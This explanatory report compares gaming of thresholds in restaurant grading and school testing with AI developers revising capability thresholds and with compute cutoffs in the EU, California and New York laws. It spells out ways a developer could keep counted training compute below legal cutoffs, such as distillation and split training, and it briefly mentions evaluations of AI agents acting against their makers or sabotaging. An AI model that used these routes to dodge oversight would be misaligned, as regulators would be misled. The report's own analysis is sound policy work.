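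The successful studies of restaurant inspectors also needed more than counts. Makofske compared inspectors' choices that could change a grade with similar choices that could not. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare what a developer wrote privately, before it reached a verdict, with what it then published. METR did this for one section of one report, and learned more about Anthropic's statement than it could have from a list of 20 pass/fail results. It could do this only because Anthropic agreed to share the private version.

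## Who sets AI capability thresholds and how they have been revised

AI developers can revise their own capability thresholds. US states had a similar power in the 2000s, when they chose the pass marks by which the federal government judged their schools. A New York restaurant owner, by contrast, can clean the kitchen or argue with the inspector to get a better score, but cannot change the score required for an A.

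### State pass marks under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required every state to bring all its pupils to a "proficient" level in reading and maths by 2014. Schools that missed the rising yearly targets faced sanctions. But each state wrote its own tests and set its own pass mark, so a state could protect its schools from sanctions by making "proficient" easier to reach.

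The National Center for Education Statistics checked for this using a national test given to a sample of pupils in every state. Suppose a state reports that 70% of its fourth-graders are proficient, and the same share of fourth-graders score at least 210 on the national test. The state's pass mark is then equivalent to 210. If the state reports 78% two years later, and 78% now score at least 203, the pass mark has fallen by 7 points on the national test's scale.

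In a 2009 study, the agency found that 15 states had lowered their standards in reading or maths between 2005 and 2007, in at least one of the two grades it examined. Maine, Oklahoma and Wyoming had lowered them in both subjects and both grades. Eight states had raised a standard, and the rest showed no clear change or lacked comparable data. If no state belongs to both groups, 15 of the 23 states that changed their standards lowered them. If each state had been equally likely to raise or lower its standards, 15 or more would have lowered them about 10.5% of the time, so this is only modest evidence of a general decline. In a later study, the agency found that most states that substantially changed their tests between 2007 and 2009 adopted tougher standards.

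The method can also show a fall in a state's standard when the pass mark hasn't changed. If teachers coach pupils for the state test, more pupils pass it while their national scores stay the same. Some of the 15 states may therefore have had inflated scores rather than lower pass marks.

### Anthropic's security requirement, May 2025

Anthropic's revisions are easier to follow because the company publishes old versions of its policy and a log of changes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a fixed set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), for each capability threshold. ASL-3 included protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft by criminals and most other attackers.

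Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 14, 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Anthropic reasoned that the danger from biological weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by jailbreaking the public version than by theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so the company judged that they hardly affected the risk.

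The argument about likelihood is reasonable, but it left out the people best placed to commit the theft. Anthropic also made the change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Under the old wording, the company would have had to show stronger protection against its own staff, find an interim measure or delay the release.

Anthropic had once before changed rules that it struggled to meet. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of its original policy, all of which it thought posed minimal risk. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the new policy extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Tests in one area had not been designed to establish a required safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing, and the new policy dropped the sixfold figure. The company said nobody could yet predict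 such a margin with confidence.

### Version 3.0: recommendations and arguments

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from February 24, introduced the current split between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's stated reason is that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

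The change mattered most for the highest thresholds. Under version 2.2, a model that could double the pace of AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by governments. Version 3.0 only recommends security of roughly that strength. Anthropic said that one company might find such requirements impossible to meet. It also said that it could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to satisfy by defining them differently, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

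It also stopped specifying fixed levels for future models. Instead, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. Anthropic explained that specific lists of controls for future abilities had proved "overly rigid".

A less noticeable change is in how the policy handles doubtful cases. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Version 3.0 applies the AI-research threshold when the company determines that a model has the ability. Under version 2.2, an estimate as close to the threshold as METR's 1.9 would have been hard to treat as anything other than a crossing.

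Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, so the weakening affected only future ones. The company also introduced its risk reports, which cover some unreleased models, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals.

### The wording of the AI-research threshold

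Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research three times since version 2.2.

| Version | When a model or the company crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | A model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" (a higher threshold covered doubled progress) |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
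| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and "could lead to even greater acceleration" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI helped much, and further acceleration must seem "likely" |

Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold, which was based on the work of an entry-level researcher, two weeks after Anthropic had said that crossing it was becoming difficult to rule out. Anthropic gained little from the removal, although the timing looks suspicious. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful aims. It was already publishing reports on that risk voluntarily. The removal did eliminate an early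 warning, and Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that adding lower thresholds again might be sensible.

Readers then asked whether "two years of progress in one" meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies progress, which is much harder to double. In its example, computing and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain. The old wording fits this reading better, so the company's description of the change as a clarification is fair. Version 3.1 also added another way for a model to cross the threshold, which is to replace Anthropic's research staff.

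The July revision made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose progress would have slowed to 0.8 times its old pace without AI, but AI has raised it to 1.7 times. Progress is then 2.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which crosses the threshold in version 3.1. But it is only 1.7 times the old pace, which does not cross the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace might simply continue. It admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

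Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, one week before the cutoff date for the August risk report's assessment of the company's models. In that report, Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below 2. It is unclear whether the old wording would have led to a different answer.

### The biological threshold

Version 3.0 widened the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in one respect and narrowed it in another. Version 2.2 had covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Version 3.0 added other expert-backed teams, but counted only weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

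In May 2026 Anthropic lowered the required damage to "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 but raised the ability required of the model. Previously a model had to significantly help a team. Now it has to "functionally substitute" for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, at every stage from design to release. The company said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now covers a model that could replace such a specialist in work on a weapon about as bad as COVID-19. It no longer covers one that greatly helps a team with a far worse weapon but can't replace the specialist.

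Version 3.0 also left out radiological and nuclear weapons. It left out cyberattacks too, which version 2.2 had only listed for continued study. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy. Williams and Freund guess that the company no longer considered these risks likely to be catastrophic. In August, Mowshowitz still found the omission of cyberattacks odd.

### Competitors' conduct

Williams and Freund trace the exception for competitors' behaviour in Anthropic's policy to the first version, in 2023. It then applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

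In Version 3, Anthropic promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them in certain circumstances, whereas it used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model past the AI-research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if necessary to match competitors that all have strong safeguards. The table of commitments doesn't cover the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is probably the most common situation.

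OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, added in April 2025, that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In the same revision, OpenAI reduced the four risk levels of its 2023 draft to two and stopped tracking persuasion, which it now handles through other policies. It said the framework should cover only risks that meet certain criteria, such as being measurable, severe, and either sudden or irreversible.

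Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do society little good if only one company uses them. Later revisions of its framework have mostly added thresholds, including one for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and the lower Tracked levels in April 2026. Staff may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, so that threshold can change in response to a result without the framework being revised.

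These exceptions are reasonable, since one developer pausing alone may achieve little. But they also give each developer a reason to describe its competitors as careless, and outsiders can rarely check what safeguards a competitor uses on unreleased models.

### The dispute over version 3

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) argues that the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. In this view, the fixed levels were useful because they forced Anthropic either to take an expensive precaution or to admit that it had not. Mowshowitz adds that a company that only has to convince itself can always find an argument when enough is at stake, and that nothing in the new policy automatically blocks a release.

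Williams and Freund share some of this concern. They write that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a risk report in which a developer calls the danger unacceptable but still justifies a release would attract less attention. They also fear that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it partly by arguing that the old policy distorted judgement. As Williams and Freund explain his argument, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky is describing, from inside the company, the incentive that a notch creates. A smaller penalty should make honest answers easier, just as Las Vegas inspectors recorded minor violations more fully once these no longer affected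 the grade.

The drawback in Las Vegas was that minor violations no longer counted towards the grade posted in the window. Anthropic may likewise become more honest about whether its models have reached its thresholds, because less depends on them.

Williams and Freund think that Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and used the exception for competitors, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, partly because they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and because relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down the risk that its own models added. Their argument is strongest if the old promise already had no effect, because dropping a promise that still made Anthropic more careful would have given up that benefit.

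Karnofsky's side also argues that a company works harder towards goals it can reach. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* provides some evidence for this. It reports that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, nearly three months early. However, Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it had met it. Its November pause on general releases is better evidence that a flexible policy can still lead to costly restraint, although it cannot show what the company would do if a careless competitor were about to overtake it.

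### Timing, direction and approval

A change log may not show whether a developer revised a threshold to correct an error or to suit itself. Useful evidence includes whether the developer already knew a result that the change would affect, whether the change reduced its obligations, and whether someone without a stake in the result approved it.

The May 2025 security change looks the most suspicious in timing and direction, because it removed a requirement just before it would have applied. The July 2026 revision also came at a suspicious time and made the threshold harder to meet, but four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met under the stricter wording. A company that had raised the threshold to stay below it would probably have waited longer. Version 3.0 is harder to classify. It reduced the company's future obligations as its models approached the higher thresholds, but Karnofsky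 had been pressing for the change since February 2025, before Anthropic had placed any model under ASL-3. That makes a last-minute attempt to avoid those obligations less likely, though people can also foresee a burdensome obligation a year ahead.

Anthropic's process for approving threshold changes is weak at every stage. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who judge the company's risk reports, also propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no stated veto over a new threshold. However, Anthropic publishes each revision by the day it takes effect, and it described the changes to both thresholds near the start of its August risk report.

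The states' changes to their pass marks were visible because the national test did not change with them. AI thresholds written in words have no such common scale, so outsiders can see that the wording has changed but often can't tell how much stricter or looser the threshold has become. A developer could provide much of this information by assessing its latest model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

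## Training-compute cutoffs in law

Several laws avoid the vagueness of verbal thresholds by setting a cutoff on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As with a New York restaurant's inspection score, everyone knows the cutoff in advance, and a lower number is better for the party being judged. But the number measures computation rather than capability, so a developer can sometimes reduce it without making the model less capable.

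### Counting the operations

Developers usually estimate this total, called training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, perform about 10^25 operations if they run at 40% of that speed for 30 days.

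The other method estimates compute from the model's design. For a typical large language model, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor is 6 because, for each token, each parameter is used in about two operations to process the token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, and just over 10^25 to train on 17 trillion.

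Both methods leave the developer some choice of assumptions, which it must document. In its examples, the Commission assumes that chips run at 50% of their peak speed, and assuming 35% instead would lower the estimate by 30%. The Commission also accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 9.7 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.25 × 10^25 and still be within the margin.

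### The cutoffs and what they trigger

The European Union's AI Act has a cutoff of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". The consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows that a July 2026 amendment left this cutoff unchanged. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026, and these can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

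California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, sets its training-compute cutoff at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law of its kind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical incidents. Only developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

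Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, but the final version adopts California's definition, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the New York and California laws.

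The European cutoff is less final than the one between 13 and 14 points in New York's restaurant grades. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the cutoff or will cross it, and can argue at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer must supply the evidence, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and its safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 may therefore still have the same duties, which should weaken the incentive to stop there if developers believe the Commission will use this power.

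The incentive to stay below the line also varies between companies. A company with several models above it already has testing and security in place, so keeping another model below saves fairly little. A smaller developer approaching the line for the first time has more to gain from staying under it.

### Fewer counted operations, similar ability

A developer can lower the count honestly by training a smaller model or stopping sooner, which usually produces a weaker model. The cutoff then works as intended, as a restaurant grade does when an owner repairs a sink. Other methods lower the count but keep most of the model's ability.

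One is distillation, in which a small student model is trained on the outputs of a larger parent model. Suppose a parent with a trillion parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It then generates a trillion tokens of training text, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 3 × 10^24. The Commission's guidelines count generating the text and training the student, but not training the parent, so the student's total is 5 × 10^24, half the cutoff.

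| Computing used for | Counts towards the EU cutoff? |
|---|---|
| The main training run, fine-tuning and other direct training | Yes |
| Writing private training data, including text the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Writing training data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
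| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Safety tests, failed experiments and research into better methods | No |

Because discarded text counts, if the developer in the example keeps only the best tenth of what the parent generates, the parent must produce 10 trillion tokens. That takes 2 × 10^25 operations, which puts the student over the threshold. But if the developer makes the text public, none of this compute seems to count, because the Commission says public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

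Keeping the parent private does not necessarily exempt it from the law. Under the guidelines, a model can count as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. The developer may therefore have duties for the parent but not for the student that the public uses. The student might be covered too, because the Commission treats whatever a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, which could include a distilled student.

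A developer could also stop the main training run early and improve the model afterwards, but both the EU and California count the compute used for this later work. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the state's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications.

A gap remains when a different company does the later training. In the EU, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.15 × 10^25 is above the 10^25 cutoff, but neither company has to notify anyone, because the second is below its limit of 3 × 10^24 and the first counts only its own training. If the second company adds 4 × 10^24 instead,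 it becomes responsible for the new model and must count the original's compute too, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25.

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, a third is 3.3 × 10^25, so a company could modify it using about three times the EU's main cutoff without taking on these duties. The Commission uses a proportion because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, a tenth as high in this example. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set a fixed limit, covering fine-tuned versions of large models from 3 × 10^25 operations. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

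None of these totals includes the computing a model uses to answer questions after its release, yet the same models did much better in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests when they had larger token budgets.

### Is there bunching below the line?

Nobody seems to have published a test for bunching in training compute, using either the model database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI or any other data. There is some indirect evidence that the EU cutoff does not stop most developers from exceeding it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the cutoff in the coming months. A few others could still stop just short of it.

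The usual estimate of bunching, which compares actual counts with a smooth curve, would work here with some changes. Training compute varies by factors of thousands, so an analyst should compare the number of models in bands of equal ratio, such as 7 × 10^24 to 10^25 and 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^25. A shortage above the cutoff would be more convincing evidence of the law's effect if it appeared only after developers knew about the cutoff, and only for models they offered in Europe. The analyst should also check 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25, where the main rule sets no cutoff. Developers and outside estimators may both favour round numbers, which could create a cluster at 10^25 even without a law.

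Even clear bunching would not show whether developers had trained weaker models or found substitutes for training. But if models just below 10^25 did much better on tests than their training compute predicted, distillation or some other substitute would be a likely explanation.

Estimation error would make bunching below a compute cutoff hard to detect. Suppose there would naturally be 50 models in each tenfold range of training compute. About six would fall between 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25. If the developers of all six trimmed their runs to just below 10^25, accurate data would show six fewer models above the cutoff. But if outsiders' estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, about 58% of the six would appear above the cutoff without trimming and 50% with it. The expected count above the cutoff would fall by only about half a model, which no statistical test could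 detect.

Errors this large are plausible because many developers do not publish their training compute, though they know much more about it than outsiders do. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says that companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether their models meet the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, which uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

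The EU's AI Office is in a better position to run the test. Most developers of general-purpose models must record the computing they used and show it to the office on request, even if the model is below 10^25. The office could collect these figures, and the assumptions behind them, for models on both sides of the cutoff. A developer that consistently chose low estimates only for models near the cutoff would stand out, much as lenient inspectors did in Los Angeles.

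### Compute as a first filter

The main arguments about these cutoffs date from 2024, before any of the duties applied. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute was a good first filter because models trained with more compute were generally more capable, developers could estimate the figure before training began, and outsiders could in principle verify it. A high cutoff would also spare most small developers, because large training runs were expensive. Heim and Koessler wanted the cutoff used to select models for closer scrutiny, not to determine which safeguards those models needed.

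Sara Hooker argued the same year that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed cutoff to work. Smaller models were outperforming much larger, older ones, and techniques applied after the main training run could improve a model's abilities a lot with little extra compute. Hooker preferred a cutoff that would be adjusted as the field changed and combined with other measures of risk.

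The EU's rules have since met some of these objections by counting the compute used for later training and private synthetic data, and by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. But gains from extra compute at inference have strengthened another of Hooker's criticisms. The threshold is also less selective now that so many models exceed 10^25.

Progress in AI creates two opposite problems for a fixed cutoff. Training methods improve each year, so a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations can do more, and a law that aims to catch a particular level of danger should lower its cutoff. A law that aims to catch only the most advanced models should raise it, because those models use more compute each year. The EU defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the cutoff. California's legislature acknowledged the first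 problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), where it warned that models from smaller companies, or ones behind the frontier, may also pose catastrophic risks in future.

Developers cannot move these cutoffs, but governments that want to help local companies can press for changes, as US states did by lowering their own pass marks. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU cutoff to reduce the burden on their firms. It also names Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, among the experts who support a revision, so the case for one is not only commercial. The Commission must update the number when necessary to keep up with technology, and can do so without amending the whole Act. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026)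 lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year, but as of April it had not committed to a change.

There is a similar debate in the United States over a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that it would burden smaller developers while richer companies could easily absorb the cost (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). A higher cutoff would spare smaller developers, but it would also exempt more capable models from closer scrutiny.

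## Designs that make a threshold harder to game

Raising or lowering a cutoff still leaves someone just on the wrong side of it, with the same reason to get to the other side. Other changes to a threshold can reduce what a developer gains by gaming it, or make it harder to game. No single design prevents all four of the main ways an AI developer can get a false "below the threshold" result: testing a model weakly, reporting only the results it likes, resolving doubtful cases in its own favour, and moving the threshold.

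### Scorers who do not depend on the developer

When New York City sent Regents papers to teachers from other schools, the bunching at the pass mark almost disappeared. But many inspectors in Los Angeles and Las Vegas were lenient even though they did not work for the restaurants, so a separate employer isn't always enough. The difference may be that the teachers never met the students whose papers they marked, while inspectors meet the restaurant owners in person.

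AI evaluators can't keep that much distance, because the evidence they need is inside the company. In 2025 Anthropic let METR read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models, a critique of that report by Anthropic staff, and the internal evidence it had used to place Claude Opus 4 below a higher autonomy threshold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* then presented a pilot study, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their makers' intentions.

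Evaluators have since gained closer access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving access like an employee's on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

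*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, redact the evidence for them. In the November assessment of its research speed, it could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. In the four-company pilot, by contrast, METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The power to redact may therefore matter much more for some subjects than for others.

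Evaluators independent of AI money are also hard to find in such a small field. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, follows AEF-1, a standard that requires evaluators to publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was unrestricted donations, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. This disclosure helps readers, but an organisation that gets about a third of its revenue from one company's staff could still lose income by offending them.

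Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its people have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

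METR's public criticism of Anthropic in November, two months after Gyges wrote, is some evidence that METR isn't captive. The point about authority still stands, because a developer that invites an evaluator in can withdraw the invitation. Only a legal right of access would change that. Mowshowitz supports a one-off version, in which Congress would subpoena the full evidence. The Regents result also suggests dividing the work between an embedded team that collects the evidence and a second group that gives the verdict without ever meeting the developer's staff.

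### Equal re-checking on both sides

Under New York's old Regents rule, schools re-marked exam papers that had narrowly failed but not those that had narrowly passed. Bunching fell sharply when the state ended this practice.

AI testers can easily adopt the same one-sided habit without meaning to. If a model does surprisingly well on a weapons test, staff will look for a leaked answer or a scoring fault, but they may accept a low score without checking it.

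Suppose a round of tests gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, and a company repeats the round only if the model comes out above the threshold, then uses the second verdict. A model that really is above the threshold will be judged below it 36% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). If the company instead repeats every round, and runs a third when the first two disagree, this falls to about 10%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent. Two rounds with the same inadequate token budget will probably give the same wrong verdict, so the second needs different testers or a different set-up.

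Treating both verdicts equally costs more and may not be cautious enough. A dangerous model wrongly rated "below" the threshold is left with weak safeguards, whereas the opposite error wastes money on unnecessary safeguards. A regulator might therefore want to re-check "below" verdicts more often than "above" ones, which is the reverse of the Regents rule.

Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires outside review of a "below" verdict only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not asked by the August report. Anthropic did voluntarily let METR review its "below" verdicts in February and August.

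### Hidden and random cutoffs

In the simple model of bunching, about a tenth as many subjects passed wrongly when the cutoff was random as when it was known. In England's phonics check, the spike at the pass mark disappeared the first time schools did not know the mark in advance.

A company that faces a fine needs to know in advance what the law requires, and the public needs to be able to check that the authority applied its own rule. The public can't check this while the threshold is secret. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 what qualities thresholds should have. The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold and that governments should be able to enforce it.

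Cryptography can prove that the authority didn't change a randomly drawn cutoff after seeing the results. Before the tests, the authority publishes a digital fingerprint of the cutoff combined with a long random key. Nobody can work out the cutoff from the fingerprint, but once the authority releases the cutoff and the key, anyone can confirm that they match. This doesn't make the results fair, since two equally capable models could get different verdicts from different draws. This luck evens out over thousands of restaurants, but not over a few models a year. Every possible cutoff would also have to be below the level at which models become dangerous, or chance would sometimes let a dangerous model through.

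Random audits have most of the same advantages, and the rule itself stays public. Suppose a false pass is worth 8 to a developer, outside testers repeat a random quarter of the tests that gave a "below" verdict, and a developer they catch loses the benefit and pays a penalty. Cheating then offers a three-quarters chance of gaining 8, or 6 on average, against a one-quarter chance of paying the penalty, so it stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 24. Tax authorities use random audits, and companies don't usually complain that this makes tax law uncertain.

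None of the three companies' frameworks includes a hidden or random cutoff, and one that a developer drew for itself would be useless.

### Publishing the score and its uncertainty

When a developer publishes a model's score, readers can see a near miss, so the developer gains less in reputation by scoring just under the threshold. A report that says only "below the threshold" gives the same impression whether the model scored 48% or 8%. METR made a similar point about the wording of Anthropic's August report.

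For a threshold of 50%, a useful result might read "48%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 58%, on 100 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt; all five runs attached". The token budget and the list of runs may matter more than the interval, because the interval covers only chance variation in which tasks the model solved. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, for example, varied more between reasonable methods than its main margin of error suggested. If the score was badly elicited, a narrow interval could mislead readers more than no interval.

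Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific judgements. Companies could also learn details from one another that are legally and socially awkward for competitors to share in private. Outsiders could tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one, which is hard when they see only a verdict. Cotra, who works at METR, admits that METR does not fully meet this standard. Its report on an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face described the methods but left out the prompts and the code.

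Publishing exact scores doesn't remove the notch, since a developer at 51% still has to add safeguards that one at 49% avoids. Detailed results can also help competitors and, in biology, possibly criminals. As long as testing is voluntary, requiring exact scores may reduce participation, as exact grades deter mediocre firms in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model.

### Duties that rise in small steps

In the simple model, a prize of 8 at a single cutoff attracts everyone up to 4 points below it. If the rater instead divides the prize into four steps worth 2 each, spaced five points apart, each step attracts everyone up to 2 points below it. With 100 subjects per point, the number who move rises from 400 to 800, while the total number of points they add stays at 800. But each of them gains only a quarter of the prize, so the total value of undeserved rewards falls from 3,200 to 1,600.

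Small steps help much more if cheating has a fixed downside, such as the risk that a colleague will report it. If that downside equals 1, everyone within about 3.7 points of the cutoff still gains by cheating for a single prize of 8. Nobody gains by cheating if the prize is split into sixteen steps worth 0.5 each, spread over 20 points.

The restaurant evidence supports lowering the stakes attached to a threshold. Las Vegas inspectors recorded minor violations more fully once those violations stopped affecting the grade, and Los Angeles inspectors became more lenient when a new penalty raised the stakes. But teachers grading New York's exams were just as generous whether or not their school was under pressure, so lowering the stakes for the organisation doesn't always help.

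Britain's nuclear regulator uses a graded scheme of this kind. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Within that hundredfold range, operators must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An operator in that range gains little by slightly understating its risk, because its duties barely change.

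AI companies use only a few large steps, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels. Some safeguards could change gradually. For example, a company could widen access to a model's advanced cybersecurity abilities in stages. Other decisions are all or nothing, such as whether to start a training run.

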